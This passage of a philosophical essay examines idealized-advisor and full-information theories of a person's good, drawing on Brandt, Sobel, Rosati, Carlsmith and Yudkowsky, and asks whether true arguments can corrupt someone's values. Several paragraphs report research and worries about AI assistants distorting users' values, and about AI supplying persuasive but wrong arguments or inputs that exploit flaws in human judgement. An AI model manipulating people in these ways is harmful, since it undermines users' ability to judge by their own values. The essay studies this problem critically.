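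The exceptions about other people and later selves mostly disappear when the idealized self only gives advice, because it doesn't trade or smoke. It can know that the harm from smoking is 16 and want the actual woman to abstain and not to read the leaflet. Arbital's version of extrapolation also gives the idealized self more self-control than the actual person has.

Groups are less well protected. Yudkowsky's machine needs people's extrapolated wishes to agree, and people who know their exact place in society may not agree on a safety net they would all have wanted behind a veil of ignorance. If the machine models them as growing up together, they might also follow one another's conclusions, as the drivers did at the junction.

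Painful beliefs matter less for an advisor, because we are asking what it wants for the actual person, not how it feels about what it learns. Pain strong enough to stop the advisor from thinking is a different problem, which Good's proof doesn't cover because it assumes the ability to choose well.

Caution about risk is harder to stipulate away. If Buchak is right, how much weight to give the worst case is partly up to each person, and an idealized self without the trader's caution would be less like the trader. But full information makes the caution harmless. Someone who knows which state of the world is actual can choose the best act for that state, and so does at least as well in every state as someone who chose without knowing. Even when the trader squares her probabilities, the infallible forecast is worth 50 + 0.4² × 50 = 58 to her, more than the 50 she gets without it. Likewise, someone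 who knows the colour of the marble will bet only if it is black. In these cases the damage comes from partial information, which a filter can produce.

### When learning changes the utilities

Suppose the trader can get the infallible forecast only from a book that also argues for a different way of life. As before, choosing without the forecast is worth 50, and choosing with it would be worth 70 if the book did not also change her values. But she thinks there is a one-half chance that the book will convert her, and that she will then spend tomorrow giving away her stock in the street whatever the weather. She currently values doing that at 10. By her present utilities, reading the book is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40, which is less than the 50 she can expect without reading it. She should read it only if the chance of conversion is below one third.

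She will be content afterwards whatever she does. If the book converts her, she will be glad she read it and may feel sorry for her former self for caring so much about umbrellas. If it doesn't, she will have a useful forecast. If she never opens it, she will keep her current values and see no reason for regret. So asking which choice she would later approve of doesn't help her decide.

A friend could instead read the book and tell her only what the weather will be. By her present utilities, this filter would be worth 70, which is more than not reading the book and 30 more than reading all of it. Savage's result on partial observations rules out such a gain from filtering for anyone whose utilities stay fixed.

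These figures assume that giving the stock away is really worth 10, as the trader now thinks. Suppose instead that she trusts the book on questions of value. London and Mohseni's theorem does not cover outright conversions, but she can borrow its condition that she value an option now as much as she expects to value it after reflection. If she would value giving the stock away at 110 if converted and still at 10 if not, she should value it at 60 today. She would then prefer it to selling newspapers even before reading the book. Reading the book would be worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 70 = 90, so she should read it.

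Both calculations involve the same book and the same chance of conversion. Reading is worth 40 against 50 for not reading in the first, and 90 against 60 in the second. The results differ because in the second she counts the conversion as learning something about value. She cannot determine from either calculation whether she should count it that way.

Bostrom's catalogue also includes information that can change a person's values gradually. People can pick up the traits of those around them even when they know the example is bad and don't want to follow it. He also cites Nietzsche's warning that too much history can drain a person's zest for life, and suggests that knowing a lot about the dark side of human motives may make people more cynical than they would wish to be. He adds that too much fear of bad influences is stultifying, and that an extreme love of purity can produce intolerance.

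The usual ways of idealizing a person do not remove this exception. Full information includes the contents of the book. Flawless reasoning from ends to means doesn't help, because the conversion replaces the ends. Asking the idealized trader for advice doesn't help either, since once converted she would probably want the actual trader to give away her stock too. A designer could stipulate that the idealized self keeps the actual person's utilities whatever it learns, and Good's theorem would apply again. But that self could correct only mistakes about means, like Fred's mistake about the boxes. It could tell the trader which goods to stock, but not whether she was right to care so much about selling them.

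## Could knowing everything disable the idealized self?

Good's theorem assumes that a person who has looked at the evidence can still compare her options and choose the best one. An idealized self with full information might lose that ability because it has to absorb so much, often in vivid detail. Several philosophers have argued that nobody could do this and still give useful advice. Some of them were responding to Richard Brandt, who had explained in detail how facts are supposed to affect a person's desires.

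### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Desires that would survive this are rational, and the rest are irrational. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, traces the test to actual therapies that make patients face facts about what they want. Brandt kept the facts but dropped the therapist's prestige, moral language, rewards, punishments and relaxation exercises, because these can all pass on somebody's values and he wanted only evidence and logic to affect the result. He could then replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" without relying on any other value word.

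Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, illustrates the test with someone who wants children and keeps picturing the dirty nappies, the sleepless nights and the endless squabbles. If the desire would fade, Brandt must call it irrational. Hubin thinks many harmless desires would fail in the same way. A man who fancies tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from. A woman might not want to spend her life with her partner if she knew every thought he had ever had. Hubin sees no reason for either to give up the desire. The man can eat without dwelling on the cow, and the woman will never learn those thoughts. Their desires would fade only because he is squeamish and she is insecure.

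Hubin contrasts these cases with that of an investor who wants shares in a company that is about to crash. Learning about the crash would rightly end her desire, because she wanted the shares only to make money. Brandt asks only whether a desire *would* survive the facts, but Hubin thinks what matters is whether it *should*. Brandt can't easily accept this correction, because "should" is a value word and he was trying to explain value without using value words.

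Hubin also imagines an extreme case of destabilizing information, in which vivid awareness of all the relevant facts might put the brain into an electrochemical state that caused bizarre new desires or ended the capacity to desire at all. None of the person's desires would survive this, so all of them would be irrational by Brandt's definition, including the desire to avoid pain. Hubin concludes that such a collapse would show nothing about the person's original desires.

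Desires that ought to fail the test can also pass it. Sennett mentions a compulsive eater who knows exactly what he is doing to his health, and an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still drinks. If no amount of reflection would weaken these cravings, they are rational on Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this, remarking that people learn some desires so firmly and so early that nothing extinguishes them. Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. The alcoholic's craving would then no longer count as rational, but the new category would not help with the case of the man who wants tripe.

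Brandt worried more about condemning too many desires than too few. According to the theory of conditioning he relied on, a person might be able to remove almost any learned desire, including a liking for Christmas carols or affection for his mother, by repeating the right reminders. Brandt therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the repetitions "would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this is no restriction, because what would actually happen in an imagined course of therapy is still imaginary. That seems too strong, since a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But Brandt's restriction makes a desire's rationality depend on how hard it is to remove. If a man could talk himself out of loving his mother but not out of drinking, his love would count as irrational and his desire to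 drink as rational.

### The same fact, shown differently

Vivid facts can also strengthen a desire. Miyazono discusses the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's principle that a desire has stronger effects the more vividly a person perceives or imagines things associated with its object. Suppose a clerk has a mild wish to humiliate a colleague. Full information includes how the colleague's face would look during the humiliation, and picturing it could make the wish strong. The clerk would also have to picture the colleague's misery that evening, but this would restrain him only if he minded it. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard likewise denies that vivid awareness of the facts settles what is rational. A person can be sure that a fact would move him if he dwelt on it, and still ask whether it makes sense to be moved.

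J. David Velleman pointed out a further gap in Brandt's instructions in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The effect of a fact on someone's desires depends on how the person represents it. A woman deciding whether to have a knee operation could read that nine patients in ten recover fully, study a diagram of the joint, watch a film of the surgery, or meet a former patient who has taken up dancing. None of these would mislead her about the operation, but the film might put her off and meeting the dancer might persuade her to have it. The instruction to represent the facts vividly doesn't specify which of these to use. Even if she used all of them, somebody would still have to decide how often she watches the film and whether she meets the dancer before or after it.

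One response is to give the idealized self plain reports instead of vivid experiences. A sentence about the origin of tripe is unlikely to ruin anyone's appetite, and a written summary of a massacre is easier to bear than a memory of one. But reports have effects of their own. Many people feel little in response to large numbers, so an advisor that learned about suffering only from statistics might care too little about it. Reports also leave out much of what an option would be like. On Sobel's account of the purpose of idealizing, a desire formed without an accurate sense of this is really a desire for something else, which the person falsely imagines the option to be. An idealization that cannot provide that sense loses its main justification.

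Sobel notes that some philosophers require less than full information. David Lewis required only that the idealized self have accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams only that it have no false beliefs. Lewis's version deals well with Hubin's examples. The man needs to imagine how the tripe would taste but not the cow, and the woman needs to imagine years of living with her partner but not the partner's secret thoughts. It also exposes the idealized self to fewer of the world's horrors, because most of them are not part of any life the person might lead. But it assumes that someone can imagine a very different life accurately without having lived it.

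### Living every life in turn

Sobel had questioned this assumption in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). As Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize the argument, it starts from two claims: some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In one of Sobel's examples, someone who has already kissed many people can no longer find out what a particular kiss would be like as a first kiss. A taster can rinse away one flavour of ice cream before trying the next, but a person can't remove the effects of a marriage before experiencing a different life.

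If both claims are true, the idealized self cannot simply live one life after another and remember them all. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of an American whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock the idealized self the first time. In every later life it would expect the news, and so would not learn what the day was like for the person who really lived that life. Sobel therefore considers the alternative he finds most plausible, in which the idealized self lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and so on. After the last life, it regains all the memories at once and compares the lives.

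Sobel's first difficulty with this is that suddenly remembering a life from one point of view may be very different from having lived it from another. Suppose a woman spent forty years as a nun in one life and was a bookmaker in another. When the memories return, she recalls feeling sure during prayer that somebody was listening, and she also recalls forty years of thinking this was nonsense. Whatever she now believes, it differs from what she believed in either life, and she may be a poor judge of how good either life was for the woman living it.

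The other difficulty is that the process might drive her insane. The number of lives alone gives some reason to fear this. A person who made one choice between two options each year for forty years would have 2⁴⁰ possible lives, more than a trillion. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) includes the complaint that gathering the necessary knowledge would take lifetimes. A defender can reply that the advisor is imaginary and can be given as much time and memory as it needs. But it would also have to cope with remembering lives in which it buried its children or spent decades in prison.

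An obvious answer is to stipulate that the idealized self is sane as well as informed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 see the appeal of this but doubt that it works. Perhaps any self that is similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for that person's good would go mad if fully informed. In that case, a self that stayed sane would be too different from the person to set that standard.

How much this matters depends on why the advisor has to resemble the person. On the evidential reading, the advisor only has to be reliable, and an unusual mind might know what is good for somebody unlike it, as a vet knows what is good for a horse. On the constitutive reading, the resemblance is necessary because the person's good depends on their own responses, not those of a hardier creature. Requiring the advisor to be sane also works as a filter, because if a certain memory would break the advisor,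 either the memory has to be removed or the advisor's response to it has to be changed. Someone would have to decide which, and the word "sane" doesn't settle it.

Campbell defends a more modest version of the comparison. His idealized self enters each life as if in a dream, takes it for reality while it lasts, and afterwards recalls exactly how each moment felt. It can repeat any life as often as it likes. It then compares the lives two at a time, and each life gets two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose the idealized self is certain that life X is more satisfying than life Z, but can't tell whether life Y is more or less satisfying than either of them. X gets 3 points, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1, so the scores put all three in order even though two of the comparisons were ties.

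Campbell gets this result by asking only which life felt more satisfying from the inside. He doesn't ask which life the idealized self would want for the actual person, because that self's own traits and commitments could corrupt the answer. He also allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and hopes that most people's idealized selves would not want it for them. His procedure may therefore show that a mind could compare very different lives by a single measure someone else chose. But an ideal advisor has to decide how much satisfaction matters compared with other things, and the nun and the bookmaker would disagree about that.

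Sobel adds that a person's outlook changes with age, and the idealized self's outlook would change too. The theory therefore gives each person a series of advisors, whose advice may conflict. Picking the advisor from one particular day looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to compare the strength of their wishes. Muehlhauser and crazy88 hope to solve this problem by having simulated versions of the person vote and bargain.

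### Better off dead

An idealized self might also stay sane through the process and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel suspects this because the idealized self has known a far richer existence. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare this advisor to someone judging what life would be like after an accident that caused severe mental damage. That person might judge the later life by how far it falls short of the earlier one, and miss how good it is in itself. Sobel worries that the advisor would recommend death out of contempt or pity for an ordinary life. The theory can't just forbid that recommendation, because a dying patient's advisor might make it for sound reasons.

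Yudkowsky, commenting on Muehlhauser and crazy88's article, traced the worry to a known feature of human judgement. People tend to evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. An advisor who has experienced a much better life would therefore see an ordinary one as an enormous loss.

This quirk can explain the advisor's dismay, but an example suggests that it can't explain the verdict. Suppose that the advisor's existence is worth 100, the actual person's life is worth 60, and death is worth 0. Measured from 100, the person's life is a loss of 40, which feels like 80 if losses count double. Death is a loss of 100, which feels like 200, so the life still seems better. The advisor would prefer death only if it made a further mistake, such as treating the life as a loss from its own position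 and death as neutral.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the advisor evaluate the outcomes rather than their distance from its own position, and to give it an accurate model of how the actual person would react to things. It would then see that a small improvement could bring that person great joy. A constitutive theorist can accept this remedy without relying on any independent standard of the person's good, because the advisor is supposed to know what each life is like for the person living it, and someone who was never in the advisor's position would not feel the pain of losing it.

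### An advisor that does not relive anything

Yudkowsky also offers an answer to the amnesia problem in his comment. He sees no need for the advisor to live the lives. A machine could build an abstract model of a person's decisions, work out a consistent set of values, and use those values to assess descriptions of the lives the person might lead. Such an advisor would not have to forget anything or later regain lost memories. It would also avoid the sentient simulations that he wants to forbid.

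This answer rejects the first of Sobel's two claims. Yudkowsky argues that the right judgement of a life is not always the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an advisor to count that craving as a reason to give him heroin now. The advisor should know that the craving would be overpowering and judge it by his present values, which include some concern for whether his future self gets what it wants.

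That seems right about heroin, but it is less convincing about experiences people tend to undervalue until they have them. A man who has never cared for a child may think of parenthood as a kind of addiction, in which parents are exhausted but insist they wouldn't choose otherwise. If the advisor goes by his present values, an accurate prediction that he would come to love his daughter may count for little, but going by his later values would also mean endorsing heroin. To treat the two cases differently, the advisor needs to know which changes of outlook count as learning, and making the model more abstract does not provide that knowledge.

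Yudkowsky acknowledges two other difficulties. Extracting a consistent set of values from an accurate model of a human would be hard because the model would be very messy. He also has no good idea how an advisor that is not conscious could hold values about conscious experience, which he likens to accurately modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

### Does the advisor still speak for the person?

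Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that even a sane and well-informed advisor may have become too different from the person it advises. One of her examples, as Norlin reports it, is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathize with the friends to understand how this feels to them. The woman may lack that ability, and so may not care that an empathetic version of herself wants her to be gentler. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order black bottom pie.

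Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. A woman who must decide whether to become attentive and sympathetic or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to take on such different characters that it might have no settled character of its own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Novelists can do something similar when they write convincingly from inside both a cruel character and a kind one without losing their own view of cruelty, though none has had to understand either character completely.

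Shemmer reports that Rosati is unsure how much authority an advisor loses by changing. Rosati does not think the advisor and the actual person have to be the same person in the ordinary sense, even though the actual person might protest that the advisor is "not really her". The advisor can have authority as long as its point of view addresses the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view. She also warns that becoming fully informed involves so many changes that it might introduce traits nobody should defer to. Robert Noggle sets a similar requirement in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, where he says that the goals used to judge how well a life goes must not be completely alien to the person's own.

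Shemmer tries to make this requirement more precise by proposing that an advisor should want something for the actual person only if it could justify the advice to that person, or to someone the person has good reason to trust. An advisor can meet this condition when warning somebody that a glass contains petrol and not gin, because the person already wants to stay alive and could in principle check what is in the glass. Shemmer argues that an advisor who has tasted vanilla ice cream can't meet it when recommending vanilla to somebody who has only had chocolate, because the advisor's preference comes from an experience, and nothing the person already wants connects that experience to a reason for choosing vanilla.

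That is stricter than people are about taking advice in ordinary life. Sobel says it would be odd to refuse to ask local people about restaurants for fear of acquiring alien desires. But he adds that we ask people we expect to be similar to us in the relevant ways. A visitor who likes mild food has little use for the favourite restaurant of someone who loves very spicy food. Each new experience and ability that makes an advisor better informed may also make it less similar to the person asking.

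Some of the objections disappear if the advisor knows less. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This might keep the advisor sane and recognizable, but Loeb objects that limiting it to the science of the person's own day would make the person's good implausibly relative to when they lived. The advisor of a smoker in 1900 might have found nothing wrong with cigarettes, though they damaged lungs as much then as now.

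Another option is to give the advisor all the relevant facts and no others. The origin of tripe is relevant to a vegetarian who has misread the menu but not to Hubin's diner, so relevance must depend partly on what the person cares about. If her present concerns set the standard, the advisor of Rosati's blunt woman will never know how her friends feel. If the standard is what she would care about with more information, somebody has to work out what that is before deciding which facts to give the advisor.

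The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described what might happen if nobody imposes a limit. He doubts that a slightly improved human could hold full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe its ideal world, which contains immensely complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

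Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he can see the point of. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe has made no error of fact or logic, and by hypothesis Joe would agree with it if he went through the same process. But he would also agree if the process had merely given him alien tastes. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that Joe cannot or has gone wrong, and whether that question has an answer.

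Carlsmith contrasts this with an imaginary robot programmed with a fixed instruction to make as many paperclips as possible. An engineer could make the robot vastly more intelligent, check that the instruction was unchanged, and know that it would still try to make paperclips. He doubts that people have such an instruction, since their beliefs, habits and desires are too entangled for anyone to expand some without changing the rest. If he is right, nobody could look inside galaxy Joe and check whether it still has the original Joe's values.

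## Can a true argument corrupt someone's values?

This doubt can arise even without imagining a vastly enlarged mind. In an example that Carlsmith published in 2021, a man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves, and that it would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. The man doesn't usually avoid books, but specifying his idealized self requires deciding whether that self reads this one.

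Carlsmith describes one view of the novel as basically brainwashing and another on which it shows readers a more compelling way to live. The altruist will hold the second view if he reads it but, as with the street trader's book, his later approval doesn't help him decide. The novel could be about a country doctor who gives up her marriage, her savings and her health for her patients. Nobody thanks her, and she realizes too late how little of her life was her own.

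Carlsmith's other example adapts the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented to ask whether people would swap real life for any experiences they liked. In this variant, which Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman, the machine produces bliss, and its users come to value time in it above everything else because their brains receive very strong reward signals. These are the same kind of signals that travel, good food or romantic love produce. A woman who cares more about her friends than about pleasure might learn that the machine would change her too.

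By using the machine, she would learn how good the bliss feels, which descriptions may not have conveyed. But she would not learn how much a good feeling matters compared with a friend. Strong rewards can also make people crave things more than they enjoy them, as with smokers who barely enjoy their cigarettes. If she came out wanting the machine more than she had enjoyed it, the machine would have created at least part of that desire. If her enjoyment explained all of the desire, she might have been wrong to rank pleasure so low.

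### Arguments that hack the brain

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky equated what is right with a computation too large for anyone to write down. It includes a person's present values and the moral arguments "that would sway me if I heard them". The novel would sway the altruist, so it seems to count as such an argument on this wording. Yudkowsky added that the computation also determines what qualifies as an argument. This could exclude the novel, but he gave no rule for doing so.

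Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* counts further arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". The extrapolation also includes the conditions people would endorse for distinguishing valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds". This distinction matters in practice because a superintelligence that listed everything capable of changing someone's mind might include rotating spirals of pixels that override the brain.

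A spiral is easy to exclude because it gives no reasons. A man who became an egoist by staring at one could not explain what he had learned, whereas a reader of the novel could cite the doctor's empty house and the patients who forgot her name. The conditions therefore have to distinguish among things that all look like reasons, and Arbital does not specify those conditions. The altruist might also endorse different conditions before and after reading the novel.

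According to Arbital, people may be wrong about some of the things they value, such as life, health and happiness, but surely not so wrong that making paperclips is the only good. An argument that it is the only good would have to be defective, even if nobody could find the flaw. Egoism is less outlandish, because an egoist still values life, health and happiness, though ultimately only his own.

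### The pill test

Arbital also uses a test case in which a pill makes people think it is right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. Nobody should take the pill on the grounds that the murders would then be all right, because it would change people's beliefs about what is right without making the murders right. Yudkowsky had used a similar pill in *The Meaning of Right*. He accepted that it might make him kill, but said that something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

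If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes everyone see seven does not add an apple. On Arbital's theory, "right" similarly refers to the result of a calculation, though one much more complicated than counting. The mind a person actually has at the time determines which calculation that is. A pill can make the person follow a different calculation, but it does not change the answer to the original one.

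The test does not apply to every kind of value. In the comments on his post *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes most goods from personal preferences. If he came to prefer almonds to walnuts, he says, it would be right for him to choose praline ice cream over rocky road, because his reason for choosing refers to his own taste. So a pill that altered his taste in nuts would change what he should order. The woman considering the experience machine therefore has to decide whether the importance of bliss in her life is more like the wrongness of murder or a taste in nuts.

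The altruist cannot justify reading the novel by saying that it will make selfishness acceptable. If the novel is a valid argument, the calculation already takes it into account, so selfishness is already right. Avoiding the book could keep him behaving altruistically, but he would be mistaken. If the novel works like the pill, selfishness is wrong and will still be wrong after he reads it. The pill test therefore rules out this reason for reading the novel, but he still has to find out whether it is more like an argument or a pill.

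### Possible marks of corruption

Perhaps an influence is corrupting if it would have worked whatever its content, but this test may be too broad. Carlsmith, again crediting Shulman, imagines an orator who could convince a listener of anything. If the orator makes someone an egoist and could just as easily have made him a saint, the listener has reason to distrust the result. But most people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of them regard this as corruption.

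The usual reason for distrusting such influences is that a method that can lead anywhere is unlikely to lead to the truth. Carlsmith points out that people who think there is no independent truth about values can't use this reason. He adds that some dangerous ideas might work only because of their content. The novel could be one of them, since it might have converted nobody if the doctor's patients had visited her every day with soup.

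Another possible mark of corruption, that the influence bypasses reasons as a pill or a spiral does, is unreliable. An antidepressant can help a mother care about her children again without giving her any argument, and she has good reason to welcome the change. Reasons can also do harm. A recruiter could spend a year showing a lonely student only true reports of his country's crimes. The student would have a reason for every step towards hatred, but he would have come to hate in large part because of what the recruiter chose to show him.

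It is also unclear what counts as good moral reasoning. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, the computer engineer Wei Dai contrasts moral argument with mathematics. Once someone has checked a proof in a consistent system of logic, they can accept its conclusion without worrying that another proof will show the opposite. Moral arguments can't be checked this way, and further arguments often reverse their conclusions. Dai says that, for all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness could be taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next. If he is right, the absence of logical errors does little to recommend the novel.

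One reply in the discussion of *Morality Isn't Logical* is that the Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek school, also reasoned carelessly about numbers and quarreled over whether irrational numbers exist, but their mistakes did not make careful arithmetic impossible. Dai answers that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so may turn out to be impossible, though he does not claim that it is.

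Many manipulators also depend on secrecy, so perhaps an influence corrupts if it works only while its mechanism is hidden. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI assistants might distort people's judgement, describes someone who cares about a forest and is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. While talking to an assistant, the person comes under pressure they are unaware of and adopts the view that economic needs should override protecting the environment.

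But some kindness needs secrecy too. If a shy man's colleagues secretly agree to take turns sitting with him at lunch, he may come to enjoy company, though he would have fled if he had known about the plan. An influence can also harm someone who knows about it. Heroin is addictive even for people who understand its pharmacology, and the novel would affect the altruist even though he knows exactly what it would do to him.

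His main worry is probably that he would hate to become an egoist. But an earlier self's disapproval can't be enough to show corruption, because many bigots would hate to lose their prejudices. *The Meaning of Right* includes a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies with an ordinary moral argument, that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. Suppose the man is gradually persuaded, and ten years later he dances at his daughter's wedding to a man of another race. His earlier self would have been appalled, but that doesn't show that anything corrupted him.

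It seems better to ask the earlier self about the process instead of the result, but his answer depends on how much of the outcome the description includes. The bigot might agree that getting to know people is a fair way to change one's mind, provided nobody told him where it would lead. The altruist would say the same of reading novels. He objects only when the process is described as reading "the novel that makes people egoists", and the bigot could likewise object to "meeting people who make you forget your principles".

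The later self's approval is no more reliable. In a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered to the extent that their value judgments don't authentically reflect their own values, which they treat as something each person must discover for themselves. This seems sensible for a study of real conversations, since the researchers don't have to decide which values are good. But the newly converted egoist could also say that he had discovered his own values.

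Sharma and colleagues also found that users more often gave positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret is much weaker evidence that nothing did, because a thorough enough corruption would also remove the values that would have led to regret.

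Finally, an influence might be corrupting if it closes off later revision. Some cults teach members to treat doubt as weakness and to drop their friends outside the group, which makes any mistake hard to correct. But some moral progress closes questions too. A woman whose ancestors defended slavery doesn't need to reconsider the case for it every year, and no pamphlet is likely to persuade her. Unlike the cult member, she can read opposing arguments and explain what is wrong with them. By that standard, though, the novel might not count as corrupting, because its readers may still be able to state the case for altruism fairly and follow every reply.

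These marks can be useful despite their exceptions, just as a fever is a useful sign of infection. But a doctor can check the diagnosis with a blood culture, while the altruist has no comparable test for his values.

### Far from familiar ground

Dai also argues that a person's values may be unreliable when an input is unlike anything that shaped them. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly can mislabel one after changes too small for a person to notice, and it may also fail on kinds of pictures missing from its training. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar problems. He suspects that these values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and behave more or less randomly outside it.

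Dai thinks even an AI that sincerely tried to help people could take them outside this region. It could give them power faster than they could learn to use it, or invent pleasures that parts of their motivation cannot resist. If they asked it for philosophical arguments, it might give them some that were wrong but extremely persuasive. And if it searched for whatever they would most approve of, it might in effect be searching for inputs on which their judgement fails.

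This is worse for an idealized self than for an ordinary person because the idealized self considers far more arguments. To use made-up numbers, if one argument in a million persuades people for reasons unrelated to its merits, someone who hears ten thousand arguments in a lifetime has about a 1% chance of ever meeting one. An idealized self that considers a trillion will meet about a million. Considering more arguments should also help it find replies to the bad ones, but it has to find them before a bad argument changes how it judges replies.

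One objection is that people can notice when a situation is strange, because they can reason explicitly as well as react. Explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agrees that reasoning and gut reactions can check each other, but notes that both can go wrong in the same direction. He expects this defence to fail against something that can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than other humans can, and he suggests that cults show humans can already get past it.

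A deeper objection is that if a person's values set the standard, nothing seems able to make those values wrong about an alien situation. Dai has no formal answer, but he appeals to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone has because a cosmic ray struck their brain seems more arbitrary than one they learned as a child or one with a deep philosophical justification. He thinks random reactions to alien situations are more like the effect of the cosmic ray, and that it seems wrong to treat them as the person's real values.

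This argument counts more against the experience machine than against the novel. The machine's rewards may be far stronger than any that shaped the woman's values, whereas people have been reading persuasive books for centuries. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't show that an influence is corrupting. Human sympathy developed among people who knew one another, and an argument for helping strangers on another continent also extends it far beyond those conditions.

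### Has the reader simply learned something?

A defender of full information can reply that someone persuaded by a sound argument has simply learned something. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so anyone who calls an argument corrupting should be able to identify a false premise or a bad step. If they can't, they may just dislike the conclusion. People have often made this complaint against teachers they found inconvenient. In 399 BC, for example, an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death on charges that included corrupting the young.

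Carlsmith sees some appeal in a related argument, addressed to people who think that all values depend on someone's attitudes. A mind with full information would have no reason to put off a decision in case it learned something new. If it chose egoism, no undiscovered fact could show that it had chosen wrongly.

The defender is right about sound arguments, but the novel may not contain one. The doctor's story shows that altruism can require great sacrifice, but it doesn't follow that nobody should make that sacrifice. To conclude that egoism is correct, the reader also needs a premise about value, such as that a life is wasted unless it is good for the person living it. The novel might be free of false statements and bad inferences only because it leaves that premise unstated.

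Yet people can learn about values without following an argument. Carlsmith also describes Denny, who is inclined to buy a $10,000 grand piano instead of giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. Denny already knows that the donation could be expected to save several lives. If he vividly imagined what saving them meant, he would want to donate. Many people would call this change an improvement, even though Denny has gained no new premise. They can't easily deny, then, that the novel might also improve the altruist, who may never have imagined what he was giving up.

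The novel's obvious fault is that it makes the doctor's losses vivid and leaves her patients in the background. An idealized self should also read a book about a child who lived because the doctor came out at night. If the altruist read both with equal care and still became an egoist, there would be a much stronger case that he had learned something. He would not have learned much about how to live from either book if he sided with whichever he had read last. But Carlsmith also considers an idea that takes over every fully informed version of a person, whatever else they have read, and is still in some sense wrong.

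### What a moral realist can say

A moral realist, in the sense used here, thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, even after idealization. She can easily make sense of how an idea could convince every fully informed person and still be wrong. If egoism is false, everyone the novel converted is mistaken, just as they would be if Bob convinced them that two plus two is five.

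A subjectivist in this debate accepts the constitutive reading, so he can't call an idea wrong for someone if it survives the correct idealization. He can say that becoming an egoist would be a loss by the altruist's present values, but the idealization was supposed to be able to correct those values. He could instead say that the correct idealization for the altruist excludes the novel, but he would need a reason other than disliking its effect.

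Yudkowsky's theory falls in between. In his comments, he calls his view of morality "real and objective, just not universal". This view lets him say that murder is wrong even for someone who has taken the pill. But the standard comes from the speaker's own mind, and one commenter objects that this leaves no room for genuine moral disagreement. If two people argue about abortion, and each uses "wrong" to mean what their own norms forbid, both could be right.

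The same problem affects the altruist and the egoist he might become. If the novel has made him follow a different calculation, the egoist is pursuing something else and holds no false belief about what the altruist called right. For a realist, the two disagree about a single question, and at least one of them is mistaken. This seems closer to the altruist's fear that he will come to believe something false about how to treat other people.

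Arbital rejects the kind of realism on which rightness is an extra, irreducible property attached to things, like a tag. It argues that no such tags exist, that brains could not detect them if they did, and that people would have no obvious reason to care about them. Not every realist believes in such a property, but any realist who thinks moral truth is independent of people's attitudes should explain how people can discover it.

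Without such an explanation, realism gives the altruist little practical help. He can define corruption as being led into moral error, but to apply that definition he has to work out whether egoism is false, using the same judgement that the novel would change. Realism does give him a reason for distrust that Carlsmith says is unavailable to people who deny any independent truth about values. If the same author could have written an equally persuasive novel in favour of altruism, the fact that this one converts its readers is poor evidence that egoism is true.

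## How easily do arguments and their order move people in fact?

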